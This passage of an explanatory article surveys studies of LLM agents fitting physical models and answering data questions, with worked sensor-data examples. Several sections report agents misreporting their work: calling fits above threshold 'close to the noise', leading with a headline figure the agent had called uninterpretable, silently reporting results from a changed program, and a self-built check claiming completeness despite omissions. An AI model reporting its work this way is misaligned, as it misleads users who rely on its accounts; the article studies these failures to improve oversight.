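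When the assistant corrects a fault that one check found, the other checks need repeating. *RealChart2Code* reports that models often broke a correct part of the chart while fixing what the user had pointed out.

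## Fitting a physical model: results the agent's own numbers contradicted

Some questions about sensor data need a model of the equipment. To predict how long a room takes to warm up, an assistant can write equations for the heater and the room. It then fits the model by adjusting the unknown quantities, such as how quickly the room gains heat, until the simulated temperature follows the recorded one. Frochte and Schmidt (2026), in *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models*, tested how well agents fit such models in Modelica, an open language for building models from parts such as springs, resistors and motors.

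### The tasks and the results

In this October 2026 study, agents received a description of a device, recordings of how it behaved and the noise level of each sensor. They built a model, wrote their own fitting program and reported the remaining error. Each run was a single attempt without feedback. There were five devices:

- a weight on a spring, with damping that the description left out
- a sled on a spring, with friction that the description left out
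- an electric motor with a flywheel
- a battery-powered drive train
- a switching magnet

Only the magnet's recordings came from a laboratory. The researchers simulated the other four devices and added random noise, so they knew the true values.

The usual measure of error is the root-mean-square error (RMSE), a typical distance between the readings $y_i$ and the model's values $\hat{y}_i$:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2}$$

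Sensor noise is random, so even a perfect model's predictions differ slightly from most readings, and its RMSE is about equal to the noise level $\sigma$, known as the noise floor. A model with a systematic error of size $b$ has an RMSE of about $\sqrt{\sigma^2+b^2}$. Frochte and Schmidt accepted an RMSE of up to $\sqrt{2}$ times the noise, which is reached when the systematic error is as large as the noise. The position sensor in the first task had 3 mm of noise, so the limit was about 4.2 mm.

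A model also has to match readings that were not used in the fitting, a test called validation. In the first task, a 1% error in the weight's mass gives an RMSE of at most 1.9 times the noise on the fitting data but 12.9 times the noise on the validation data. The validation experiment pushes the weight back and forth near its natural frequency, where a small error in the mass has a large effect.

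Of the sixteen language models tested, seven never reached the noise floor and were not tested further after three tasks. The other nine solved the task in 80 (58%) of their 138 runs on the simulated devices. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol succeeded in every run, though they had only three to five runs per task. The magnet had its own test, based on features such as closing time, and the nine models passed it in 14 of 35 runs.

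### Poor fits that the agents delivered anyway

The 58 failures on the simulated devices fall into four groups:

| What went wrong | Runs |
|---|---|
| The model missed the threshold on the data used to fit it | 39 |
| The model broke the rules on permitted parts or did not work | 11 |
| The model matched the fitting data but failed validation | 6 |
| The file still held the starting values instead of the fitted ones | 2 |

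In one of the last two runs, the agent reported values within 0.1% of the truth, but the RMSE of the model in the file was 750 times the noise.

The 39 poor fits had a median error of 3.6 times the noise. One of these runs was cut off before the agent finished. In the other 38, the agent reported an RMSE for every fitting experiment, and in 37 of them its own figures were already above the threshold. The agents dealt with this in different ways:

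- In 23 runs, the agent named an error above the noise or a limitation of the model, and delivered the model anyway.
- In 10, it described the fit as close to the noise.
- In 4, it gave the figures without comment.
- In 1, it gave figures below the threshold, but the researchers' simulation of the same file exceeded it.

Two language models sorted the 39 reports into these groups. They agreed on 35, and the researchers settled the other four. The count of 23 would be 20 if a report had to mention errors on the fitting data to count as naming the problem.

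The agents had the noise level but not the threshold, so an agent that delivered a fit with an error of 1.5 times the noise broke no stated rule. But 25 runs would have failed on their own fitting data even with a limit of three times the noise.

Here the user could find the problem only by reading past the headline result, whereas an agent that doesn't mention a missing file hides the problem from the user. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same behaviour in forecasts of a building's heating and cooling load. The agent reported that a simple model had a 22.4% lower error than a neural network. But the neural network explained less than 8% of the variation in the load, so it had barely learned anything. The agent called the headline finding "uninterpretable" in its own review, but still opened the summary with the 22.4%.

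Fei and colleagues ran 100 research tasks with each of eight combinations of model and agent software. In 660 of the 800 runs (82.5%), the agent identified a critical flaw during its review but reported its conclusion without revising it. A language model counted these cases, and the researchers consider this type of failure harder to label than most. The tasks also required a self-review, so agents had more occasion to write down flaws than they would when answering an ordinary question about sensor data.

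Agents can also keep an answer after the data behind it change. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026), researchers edited biological data to support a different answer. The agents followed the new data in 61% of runs and kept the old answer in 30%, mostly without mentioning a conflict.

### How a sudden step becomes a ramp

Many of the poor fits shared a mistake in how the agent handled the force applied to the device. The recordings included this force, sampled every 0.05 seconds, but a simulation also needs its value between samples. Many agents joined the samples with straight lines (linear interpolation), which works for a force that changes smoothly but turns a sudden step into a ramp.

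The same thing can happen with a heater. Suppose a room warms by 0.1 °C per minute at full power, ignoring heat losses. The heater comes on at 10:01, but the system records its power only every ten minutes:

1. The samples are 0 kW at 10:00 and 2 kW at 10:10.
2. The program joins them with a straight line, so the simulated power rises gradually over the ten minutes.
3. By 10:10, the simulated heater has delivered as much heat as five minutes at full power. The real one has run for nine minutes.
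4. From then on, the simulated room behaves as if the heater had come on at 10:05, four minutes late.

The fitting program can change only the warming rate. The table shows the rise in temperature since 10:00, leaving out sensor noise:

| Time | Measured rise (°C) | Simulated at the true rate, 0.100 °C per minute | Simulated at the best-fitting rate, 0.121 °C per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
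| 10:10 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 10:20 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.81 |
| 10:30 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 3.01 |
| **RMSE** | | **0.35** | **0.17** |

The fit compensates for the late start by making the simulated room warm 21% too fast, so the simulated temperature is too low at first and too high at the end. Changing the rate can't remove the error, because the rate sets the line's slope and can't move its start back to 10:01. If the sensor's noise is 0.05 °C, the error of the best possible fit is still more than three times the noise.

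Holding each sample until the next one would be worse here, because the simulated heater would start at 10:10. The program needs the real switching time, for instance from the thermostat's log, or it can treat that time as another unknown. In this example, fitting both the rate and the time recovers 0.1 °C per minute and 10:01 exactly. (If the heater had come on after 10:05, the ramp would have been early instead of late.)

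In the Modelica study, when the simulation used linear interpolation, even the true values left an error of at least 2.1 times the noise in the first task and 6.2 times in the second. None of the 38 runs that solved these tasks used plain linear interpolation, while 17 of the 22 that missed the threshold on their fitting data did. In most of those 22 runs, the agents had looked for patterns in the remaining errors, so they often searched for a problem without finding its cause.

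Software defaults may have encouraged the mistake, although Frochte and Schmidt do not test this. Modelica's standard block for time tables joins data points with straight lines by default (Modelica Association, *CombiTimeTable*), as does a simulation routine in SciPy, a widely used Python library.

Frochte and Schmidt then repeated three combinations of model and task that had often failed, this time stating the threshold. The agents solved 13 of 24 runs, compared with none of 9 under the original instructions. In 23 of the 24, the agent compared its errors with the threshold, and none described a fit above the threshold as close to the noise. Every successful run used something other than linear interpolation. But on the sled task, Sonnet 5 still missed the threshold on its fitting data in six of eight runs, four of them with the same wrong values as before. Stating the threshold led the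 agents to report poor fits honestly, but it gave them no information about the cause.

### When two models agree

The shared mistake led different models to almost the same wrong numbers. On the first task, eight runs with three models estimated the mass 1.04% to 1.06% too low. On the second, the mass was off by 2.47% to 2.64% in eight runs with models from four companies. Two of these runs agreed to four significant figures, although one used a model about 60 times the size of the other's.

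Such close agreement doesn't confirm the result, because the programs all solved the same wrong problem. Two unrelated mistakes would hardly ever match to four figures, but any program that joins the samples with straight lines and looks for the best fit will get nearly the same values. In the heater example, every program that does this gets 0.121.

Models also make the same mistakes on other kinds of task. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, whereas choosing randomly among the wrong options would give 33%. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often.

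Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim:

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. If one model accepts 10% of false claims, the other accepts 5%, and their errors are independent, both accept 0.5%. With a correlation of 0.36, the average that Gorbett and colleagues measured within model families using one method, both accept 2.9%. With 0.26, their average across families, both accept 2.2%. Choosing a model from another family helps a little in this example, but both models still accept more than four times as many false claims as they would if their errors were independent.

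The actual benefit in their tests was also small. In pairs from the same family, both models accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% in pairs from different families. With a second method, the cross-family pairs did slightly worse. Each model's accuracy mattered more than its family.

Adding more models also has limits. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the test. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on less than one item.

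The evidence is more encouraging for generated programs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, had agents write 48 programs from the same specification and ran each on a million inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected by chance. Many of the programs used the wrong circle in a geometric test. Still, letting three programs vote cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and the worst case from 10,469 to 419. Voting removes a mistake only if just one of the three programs makes it.

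The gain was smaller in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), which studied contest-style programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%, less than half the improvement that would have been possible if the programs' errors had been independent.

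### What a second model is good for

A second model can still find mistakes that the first one missed. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by one model. Two fresh reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by it and one by a different model found 56.7%. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may come from that model's ability rather than from its being different. A cheaper outside model did no better than the original one.

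*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) found that, across 37 open models and nine sets of questions, checking by a different model family improved results more than checking by the same model or a closely related one. Stronger models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family. Checking helped most in maths and logic, where a reviewer can test an answer step by step.

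A reviewer can help check a fitted model without being independent. Ordinary software could have exposed the problem in 37 of the 38 fully reported poor fits by dividing the agent's own error figure by the stated noise level. A reviewer can also ask how the program filled in the values between samples. Agreement on a fitted value, whether between two models or between two separately written programs, means more when the second calculation replaces the doubtful assumption, for example by using the thermostat's log. A new program that also joins the samples with straight lines repeats the error.

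An agent's own check can repeat an earlier mistake in the same way. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a test on open research problems, describes an agent using Claude Fable 5 that had left four planned experiments off its schedule. The agent built its completeness check from that schedule, so the check reported 41 of 41 runs complete despite the omission.

Some errors do not show up in the fit. One drive-train model in Frochte and Schmidt's study matched every experiment to within 1.03 times the noise and also passed five tests that no agent had seen. Yet in one simulation its motor took in 31.4 kilojoules of electrical energy and delivered 59.2 kilojoules of mechanical energy. The agent had fitted two separate values for a single physical constant of the motor, and errors in the battery voltage and resistance cancelled the effect on the measured current and speed. Another model comparing the curves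 would not have found the error. Frochte and Schmidt found it by comparing the motor's energy input with its output.

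## Audits of wrong answers that looked normal, and a system that refuses suspect steps

An agent can also review its own work and still deliver a wrong answer. In September 2026, the developers of RADAR, a system for data-analysis agents, examined 580 runs in which an agent called DS-STAR had scored zero. In 405 of them (69.8%), it had delivered a wrong result that looked normal. (This RADAR has nothing to do with Google's benchmark of faulty tables, which has the same name.)

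### What a self-checking agent lets through

DS-STAR was a good candidate for such an audit because its designers did not want to rely on code that merely runs. Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *DS-STAR*, describe how it works:

1. The agent writes a script that describes each data file, for example by listing its columns.
2. It plans one step, writes the code and runs it.
3. A language model acting as judge reads the question, the plan, the code and the output, and rules the plan sufficient or insufficient.
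4. If the plan is insufficient, another model either adds a step or cuts the plan back to just before the faulty one.

The loop ends when the judge approves or the agent runs out of rounds. The judge does not receive the file descriptions from step 1. Suppose the plan is to average the readings for "the office", and the code does so and outputs 640 ppm. The plan, code and output agree, but if the data also list a storeroom under "office", the judge receives no information that shows this.

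Other evidence also suggests that a judge of this kind adds little. *KramaBench* (Lai, Vitagliano and colleagues, 2025) set agents 104 tasks based on about 1,700 data files. With Claude 3.7, a single agent scored 55.8%, and a version in which another model evaluated each action scored 55.4%.

The RADAR study uses 1,054 tasks from three test sets, KramaBench, DA-Code (500 data science programming tasks) and DABStep (450 multi-step questions). RADAR's developers sorted the silent errors into five categories. Wrong scope or selection, where the agent used the wrong part of the data, affected 17.6% of the answers DS-STAR delivered. Errors in transforming the data, such as a faulty merge of two tables, affected 12.4%. If each wrong answer belongs to only one category, the other three, which include results in the wrong form, add up to about 12%.

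An audit of zero scores can miss answers that are wrong but close. For some numerical questions, KramaBench awards

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e}$$

where $e$ is the relative error. If the true average is 640 ppm and the agent reports 800, the error is 25% and the score is 0.8. A building manager might act on that figure, but it would not appear among the zero-scored runs.

### How RADAR checks a step

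RADAR leaves it to the language model to decide what a question means. It adds three things around the model:

- **A record of what the agent has seen.** When the agent explores the files, RADAR keeps the location of each piece of data and how much of the source the agent has looked at.
- **Declared operations.** The agent has to state the inputs and settings of each operation, and RADAR records these together with the result.
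- **Checks against the record.** If a proposed operation conflicts with what the record shows, RADAR rejects it or tells the agent what is wrong, so that the agent can revise it.

The check on filters shows why the record has to include how much the agent has seen. Suppose an agent wants to select the rows for "Room 214", and that name is not among the room names in the record. Whether this is a problem depends on how the agent got the list:

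| What the agent looked at | Is "Room 214" in the record? | What RADAR can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 room names in the table | No | The filter would return nothing, so RADAR rejects it |
| The first 100 of 50,000 rows | No | The name may occur further down, so this is no reason to reject the filter |

Without the second rule, the system would block correct filters whenever the agent had read only a sample. If it ignored missing values altogether, the agent could filter for a misspelt name, get an empty table and report that the room had no high readings.

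Agents also make other errors when they see only part of the data. One KramaBench question asks how often bacteria exceeded the limit at a Massachusetts beach in the summer of 2016, with missing values to be filled in from other years. The data mark missing values with "M". Lai and colleagues explain that a simple agent given a few sample rows per file may never see an "M", or may not interpret it as a missing value. An agent told that it has seen only a sample at least has a reason to look further.

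The other worked case is a merge. An agent combined two rankings of five rows each and got a table of 25 rows. When a program merges two tables on a column, the number of rows in the result is

$$\sum_k a_k b_k$$

where $a_k$ and $b_k$ are the numbers of rows with value $k$ in each table. If each value occurs once per table, two five-row tables give at most five rows. If all ten rows have the same value, they give 5 × 5 = 25.

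This invented example does the same with the five rooms that used most electricity in October and November:

```
october.merge(november, on="building")   # 25 rows
october.merge(november, on="room")       # 5 rows
```

All five rooms are in the same building, so the first line pairs every October row with every November row, giving 25 rows. The second line gives five rows if the same rooms appear in both lists. Adding up October's electricity use from the 25 rows gives five times the true total. The average is still correct because the merge repeats every row equally often, so a test that checks only averages would miss the mistake.

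The code runs without an error, but the record lists two input tables of five rows each and an output table of 25. Extra rows can be correct, for instance when a program is meant to pair each room with every hour of the day, so the row count is a reason to make the agent explain or revise the step.

### What changed over 1,054 tasks

RADAR's developers ran both agents on all three test sets with the same language model, DeepSeek V4-Flash.

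| | DS-STAR | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| Silent errors | 405 | 289 |
| Tasks with no answer delivered | 84 | 24 |
| Transformation errors, as a share of delivered answers | 12.4% | 3.7% |
| Wrong scope or selection, as a share of delivered answers | 17.6% | 15.6% |

Silent errors fell by 29%. The number of undelivered answers also fell, even though the system blocks suspect steps, so the agent usually found another way after a rejection. Even so, 28% of the answers RADAR delivered were silent errors.

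Most of the improvement came from a drop in transformation errors. Converted to numbers of answers, these errors fell from about 120 to 38, while errors of scope or selection fell only from about 171 to 161. Output errors, where the result has the wrong form, fell by 45.7%.

The two agents differ in more than their checks, so the developers also tested RADAR with parts removed. Without the checks on operations, silent errors rose from 289 to 377. When the agent started with only basic information about the files, instead of a record of their contents, silent errors rose to 409, about as many as DS-STAR made. A good record of the data therefore mattered at least as much as the rules that use it.

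RADAR was more accurate than DS-STAR on DABStep's hard questions (47.1% against 22.8%) but less accurate on the 72 easy ones (80.6% against 86.1%, a difference of four questions). On KramaBench, RADAR cost about a third as much as DS-STAR and took an average of 89 seconds per task instead of 307.

### Errors a rule can catch and errors of interpretation

A rule can catch an error if software has two things to compare, such as a filter and the values in a column, or a result and the unit the user asked for. It cannot catch a step that fits the data but misinterprets the request, because no file records what the user meant.

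That is why wrong scope or selection hardly improved. If an agent selects the wrong room, the filter check passes as long as the room exists. KramaBench has an example in a question about how many beaches stayed safe for swimming between 2002 and 2023. The column "Beach Name" contains entries such as "Cliff Pond (DCR) @ Main", which combine the beach with the place where someone took the water sample, so counting the different names counts some beaches more than once. An agent can read every name, all of them real, and still get the number wrong. Both agents that Lai and colleagues examined miscounted the beaches.

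Sometimes better documentation moves an error from one group to the other. Necula (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, had Claude Sonnet 5 write programs for 30 questions about data from Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office. One asks for the gap between women's and men's unemployment rates. The model answered each question three times under four conditions, which gives 90 runs per condition:

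| What the model received | Ran | Fully correct | Silent errors, as a share of those that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and name of the dataset | 71 | 25 | 64.8% |
| The same plus a description of the dataset's codes and units | 69 | 46 | 33.3% |
| Description and up to two retries, with error messages | 90 | 69 | 23.3% |
| Description and up to two retries, without error messages | 87 | 69 | 20.7% |

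The description reduced the number of answers with wrong filters from 39 to 4, because the model no longer had to guess the codes. Most of the remaining silent errors were results in the wrong unit or form. Necula counted each answer only under the first fault found, so wrong filters may have hidden some unit errors in the first condition.

Retrying with an error message produced no more correct answers than retrying without one. The messages covered only crashes, forbidden code and badly formatted output, so a program that returned a believable wrong number triggered neither a message nor a retry. RADAR's feedback may be more useful because it can identify a step that conflicts with the data.

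The first version of Necula's experiment shows that incomplete instructions can cause errors that look like the model's own. The grader required particular forms, but the instructions did not specify how to label the entries in a ranking or whether to write a unit as a code or in words. This omission lowered the score in the condition with error messages by 23.4 percentage points. Once the instructions stated the required forms, a wrong form was a failure to follow them.

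Even a perfect description of the columns is not enough if neither the question nor the data settles what the question means. Stoisser, Martell and colleagues (2026) built such cases in *Ambig-DS*. In one task, agents had to predict how many bicycles people would rent. The researchers renamed the rental-count column `val_1`, added a false alternative called `val_2`, and asked the agents to predict "value". They gave the false column the same values in a different order and adjusted it so that the other columns predicted it about as well as the real one.

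On 51 tasks of this type, the five agents chose the wrong column 39% to 63% of the time. Guessing would be wrong half the time, so these rates mainly confirm that the agents had no basis for choosing. More worryingly, none of them mentioned the ambiguity in any task, and they still trained a model and saved a well-formed file of predictions.

Allowing the agent to ask one question recovered much of the lost performance. But instructions that encouraged questions led the agents to ask about tasks that were already clear, and stricter instructions led them to choose an interpretation without asking when a task was ambiguous. The tasks involved prediction and the ambiguity was artificial, so the rates do not apply to questions about sensor readings.

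A meeting room with several CO2 sensors presents the same problem. Software can't tell which sensor the user wants, but it can count the series that match the question. If more than one matches, it can require the assistant to ask the user which one to use or to state which one it chose.

### Comparing the stated method with the executed one

A written requirement also makes it possible to check an answer afterwards. Dutta and Moharir call for an "execution contract", a short structured record of what the agent intends to calculate. Software can then compare the contract with the query that actually ran and with the final answer. For a sensor question, a contract might look like this:

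```
series:     CO2 in Room 214, wall sensor
period:     2026-11-23 00:00 to 2026-11-30 00:00, Berlin time
keep:       hours with people in the room
calculate:  time-weighted mean
unit:       ppm
```

Suppose the agent then runs this code:

```
co2.loc["2026-11-23":"2026-11-29"].mean()
```

The code contains no condition on occupancy and takes a plain mean. An automatic check could report both differences before the user sees an answer. If the agent had also left occupancy out of the contract, the code would match the contract on that point, and the check would pass an average that includes the empty hours. Checking code against a contract can reveal departures from the plan, but someone still has to read the plan to see whether it answers the question.

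A trace must have seven properties to pass Dutta and Moharir's full audit. It must record what the agent calculated, contain something that software can run, and refer only to tables and columns that exist. Its operations must match the request, and rerunning them on the same data must give the same result. The written answer must follow from that result, and a reviewer must be able to inspect the whole trace.

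Their experiment tested a narrower version, mainly whether the query ran, used existing columns, contained the right operations and matched the answer. They also tried two other prompts on the same 100 database questions, of which the plain request for a query had got 20 right. The table's last two columns are calculated from their results.

| What the model wrote | Right answers | Traces that passed | Right answers whose trace failed | Wrong answers whose trace passed |
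|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query only | 20 | 39 | 11 | 30 |
| Summary in words, then query | 22 | 43 | 13 | 34 |
| Contract, then query | 24 | 40 | 11 | 27 |

Dutta and Moharir focus on what they call the CAIT rate ("correct answer, invalid trace"), the share of right answers whose trace failed. It was 55.0% for the query alone, 59.1% with a summary and 45.8% with a contract. With so few right answers, the 95% interval for the contract prompt is wide (25.6% to 67.2%), so the experiment does not show that contracts lower the rate.

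Across the three prompts, 122 traces passed, and only 31 of them (25%) led to a right answer. Of the 178 that failed, 35 (20%) did. A pass was therefore very weak evidence that the answer was right. Some of the 91 wrong answers with passing traces may be defensible readings of an ambiguous question, which the benchmark marks as wrong. The checker can also reject a correct query because it is written differently from the reference.

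The checker also had a correct query for every question to compare with. In everyday use there is no such query, so a checker can only compare the agent's contract, code and answer with each other.

That comparison can still reveal mismatches. With the prompt that asked for a summary in words, 83 queries ran, but only 67 cases passed the test for agreement between the summary, the query and the answer. In at least 16 cases, then, the query did not do what the summary described, or the answer did not follow from the query. An assistant's statement that it excluded the empty hours is therefore not evidence that its code did so.

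Dutta and Moharir also recommend that an agent commit to a method before it sees any values. Otherwise it could find that CO2 stayed around 900 ppm and then choose a limit that makes the room look good or bad. They did not test this rule, and they allow exceptions for tasks such as finding outliers. Sensor data would often need an exception, because an agent that hasn't looked at the readings can't identify -999 as the code for a failed sensor. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent check the data for gaps and error codes first, then have it commit to the period, limit and calculation before it computes the answer.

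### An audit by human reviewers

Automatic checks find only the faults that their designers foresaw. For *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* (JMIR) in September 2026, people read the agent's code instead. Yilan Wu, Fu and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the records of 7,802 eyes treated for an age-related disease of the retina. They had a published analysis and its code to compare the agent's work with. (Yilan Wu is not the Wu who studied failures in his own personal assistant.)

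The agent worked in three modes: an ordinary chat, a coding tool, and a more independent mode called Cowork. In each mode, it got one of three assignments:

- propose research questions from the data alone
- write an analysis plan for given outcomes, and carry it out
- carry out a detailed plan written by the researchers

Each combination ran three times, for 27 runs in total. Eighteen of these involved a statistical analysis, and 17 of those finished. The reviewers compared the numbers with the published ones, read the code wherever the two differed, and checked the written results line by line against the log.

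One of the main outcomes was how long an eye took to reach 70 letters on an eye chart. In seven of the nine runs with its own plan, the agent included 5,794 eyes instead of 5,978. The reviewers traced the missing 184 to a strict inequality, "more than" instead of "at least". The estimated median time was 2.03 to 2.04 years in every run, so the mistake wasn't visible in the main result. Repeating the analysis didn't reveal it either, because all six runs in the chat and coding modes left out the same number of eyes.

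The researchers' detailed plan solved this problem in seven of the eight completed runs. But although the plan told the agent to leave the number of injections out of the statistical model and explained why, the agent copied the structure of the analysis and put the number back in. In four of the eight runs, this coincided with a clearly different result for the effect of better starting eyesight. The published hazard ratio, which compares how quickly eyes reach the target, was 1.43 for every five additional letters, while the four runs gave 1.22 to 1.26.

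A good plan did not guarantee good code. The two best plans led to two of the worst programs, and the least detailed plan led to the most accurate selection of eyes.

In one run, the agent switched from R to Python and divided the patients' histories into too many intervals, producing a table with 83,088 rows instead of 35,949. The model's concordance, which measures how well it ranks cases, rose from 0.749 to 0.867, making the faulty analysis look better than the correct one. As with the 25-row merge, checking the number of rows would have revealed the error.

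The same run reversed one of the results. The agent wrote that eyes with better sight at the start "paradoxically" kept good sight for a shorter time, and it treated this as a finding instead of a reason to check the code. In another run, the program crashed and the agent reported results from a corrected version without mentioning the change. Otherwise, the written results nearly always matched the log, so most errors came from the analysis rather than from copying numbers. Of the 17 longer summaries, the reviewers rated 8 fully satisfactory and found minor problems in 7 and serious ones in 2.

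Wu and colleagues recommend oversight aimed at these faults:

- State in the plan whether a boundary value counts, and avoid phrases such as "may be used".
- Name the programming language and check the number of rows after each major step.
- Compare the formula in the code with the plan, especially anything the plan excludes.
- Confirm that the summary comes from the same run as the code.
- Require tests of the statistical model's assumptions.
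- Have an expert judge whether the direction of each result makes sense.

The fifth point has some direct support. None of the original runs tested the assumptions, but when the researchers later asked for such tests, the agent ran a standard one in 17 of 18 runs. The tests also showed that the published analysis violated an assumption for several variables and did not account for patients with two treated eyes. A run that matched the published numbers could therefore still be flawed.

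Wu and colleagues conclude that the time spent on all this checking cancels out much of the time the agent saves, and that experienced analysts benefit most because they can read the code quickly. The study covers one model and one dataset, which people had already cleaned. Raw readings with gaps and placeholder values would give the agent more chances to make mistakes.

### Counterparts in sensor data

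None of these audits tested questions about a building's sensors, so their error rates do not apply to such questions. The closest tasks are in KramaBench, which has 20 environmental tasks that use data such as water tests and rainfall, and 12 astronomy tasks that use data such as satellite and solar-wind measurements. DS-STAR scored 0.25 out of 1 on the environmental tasks and 0.17 on the astronomy tasks, while RADAR scored 0.73 and 0.63. RADAR's gains over DS-STAR are large, but they come from only 32 tasks.

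The types of error are easier to transfer than the rates. The sensor examples in this table are invented:

| Error in the audits | Sensor counterpart | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong time window | A day in UTC instead of local time | Comparing the first and last timestamps with the stated period and time zone |
| Merge with too many matches | Joining hourly CO2 and occupancy by date alone, which gives 576 rows per day instead of 24 | Row count |
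| Strict inequality | Leaving out readings of exactly 1,000 ppm when the limit is "at least 1,000" | A written rule for the boundary |
| Wrong unit | Reading watts as kilowatts | Unit stored with the series |
| Excluded variable put back | Averaging in a sensor that the plan excluded as faulty | Comparing the series used with the plan |
| Choice between plausible columns | Using the duct sensor instead of the wall sensor | The user, or a record of which sensor is meant |

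An error in the time window can belong to both groups. If the contract gives the period as Monday to Sunday in Berlin time, software can verify that the code used those hours, but not that the user meant those days by "last week". If the assistant states the dates in its answer, the user can correct them.

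## Checking an answer against the raw readings: a worked example

Few assistants have checks like RADAR's built in, so the person who receives an answer often has to test it. In this invented example, an assistant reports that a meeting room's CO2 averaged 1,100 ppm from 09:00 to 17:00 Berlin time on Wednesday, 25 November 2026, and recommends more ventilation. The building manager has the raw readings and can run a few lines of Python.

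### Eight hours and 18 readings

The sensor records every ten minutes while CO2 is above 1,000 ppm and once an hour otherwise.

| Time | CO2 (ppm) | Hours | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 to 13:00 | 500 | 4 | 4 |
| 13:00 to 15:00 | 1,400 | 2 | 12 |
| 15:00 to 17:00 | 500 | 2 | 2 |

The assistant took a plain mean (left) instead of a time-weighted mean (right):

$$\frac{6\times 500+12\times 1400}{18}=1100 \qquad\qquad \frac{6\times 500+2\times 1400}{8}=725$$

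The two busy hours make up a quarter of the day but contain two-thirds of the readings. As a result, 67% of the readings are above 1,000 ppm, even though the room was above that level only 25% of the time.

Suppose the manager raises the airflow for the whole day if the daily average exceeds 1,000 ppm. The manager would then raise it based on the assistant's figure, but not based on the time-weighted mean. The room may still need more air from 13:00 to 15:00, because people there were breathing 1,400 ppm regardless of the daily average.

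Now suppose the sensor failed at 10:00 and 11:00, and the system stored 0 both times:

| Calculation | Result (ppm) |
|---|---|
| Plain mean, counting the zeros | 1,044 |
| Time-weighted mean, counting the zeros | 600 |
| Time-weighted mean of the six hours with valid readings | 800 |

None of these is 725. The first two treat the sensor failure as air with no CO2. The third is a correct average for six hours instead of eight. It leaves out two quiet hours, so the busy hours make up a third of the time instead of a quarter.

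Carrying the 09:00 reading across the gap gives the correct average of 725 ppm only because the air stayed at 500 ppm. If a meeting had raised the concentration to 1,400 ppm during the missing hours, the true average would have been 950 ppm, but this method would still have given 725.

The manager therefore needs to know about the gap. If CO2 was between 400 ppm, roughly the outdoor level, and 1,400 ppm during the lost hours, the average for the full day was between 700 and 950 ppm. That is below the manager's limit of 1,000 ppm, so the gap doesn't affect this decision, though it would if the limit were 800 ppm.

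### Six checks, in order

In the code below, `raw` holds the 18 stored readings, including the two zeros, with their times in Berlin time. Start with the range of possible values:

```
bad = (raw < 350) | (raw > 5000)
raw[bad]                      # 10:00 and 11:00, both 0
co2 = raw.mask(bad)           # marks them as missing
```

Outdoor air contains more than 400 ppm of CO2, so an indoor reading below 350 ppm almost certainly means a fault. The upper limit depends on the sensor. Checking readings against these limits catches 0 and -999 but misses wrong values within them. The check is also less useful for quantities that can actually be zero, such as a room's power use or the outdoor temperature in °C.

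Next, count the valid readings in each hour:

```
co2.resample("h").count()     # 1, 0, 0, 1, 6, 6, 1, 1
```

The zeros in this list are the lost hours, so the record covers 75% of the day. The sixes show the uneven sampling that distorts the plain mean. Counting before the range check would have made the record look complete, because every hour has at least one raw reading.

The list should also have eight entries. If the sensor stops at 15:00 and the later rows don't exist, pandas returns a shorter list instead of adding zeros. For a sensor that records at a fixed interval, the expected number of readings is the period divided by the interval. Eight hours at ten-minute intervals should give 48 readings, though a sensor stuck on one value would also pass this check.

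Then check the time zone:

```
co2.index[[0, -1]]            # 09:00+01:00 and 16:00+01:00
```

The "+01:00" is Berlin's winter offset from UTC, but it doesn't prove that the program converted the times. The room's calendar is better evidence. If it shows a meeting at 13:00, CO2 should rise then. A program that mistook UTC for Berlin time would put the rise at 12:00. The program's average could still be 725, because it would replace the quiet hour from 09:00 with the hour from 17:00, which may be just as quiet. But a manager who used its times to schedule extra ventilation would start it an hour early and stop it halfway through the meeting.

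A reader can check the units by looking at the unit stored with the series and comparing the readings with a known level. Some instruments report CO2 in milligrams per cubic metre, which at room temperature gives numbers about 1.8 times as high as ppm. The complete record would then contain readings of 900 and 2,520, both within the range above, and average 1,305. The mistake would show in the night readings but not in the share of time above "1,000", which would still be 25%. CO2 in an empty, well-ventilated room should fall to nearly the outdoor level, and here the numbers would stay well above 700.

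After that, look at the stored rows around the lowest and highest readings:

```
i = raw.argmin()
raw.iloc[max(i - 1, 0):i + 3]   # 500, 0, 0, 500
```

A room's air doesn't lose all its CO2 for two hours and then return to 500 ppm. The rows being checked should come straight from the database, because the assistant's program may contain mistyped values, like the vibration reading in the factory example. In a real record, twelve identical readings of 1,400 would also be suspicious, because the sensor might be stuck or at its upper limit. The check covers only a few rows, so it misses errors among ordinary values.

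Last, recompute the figure by another route. The function below weights each reading by the time until the next one. The final line averages each hour first and then averages the hours:

```
def weighted_mean(s, end):
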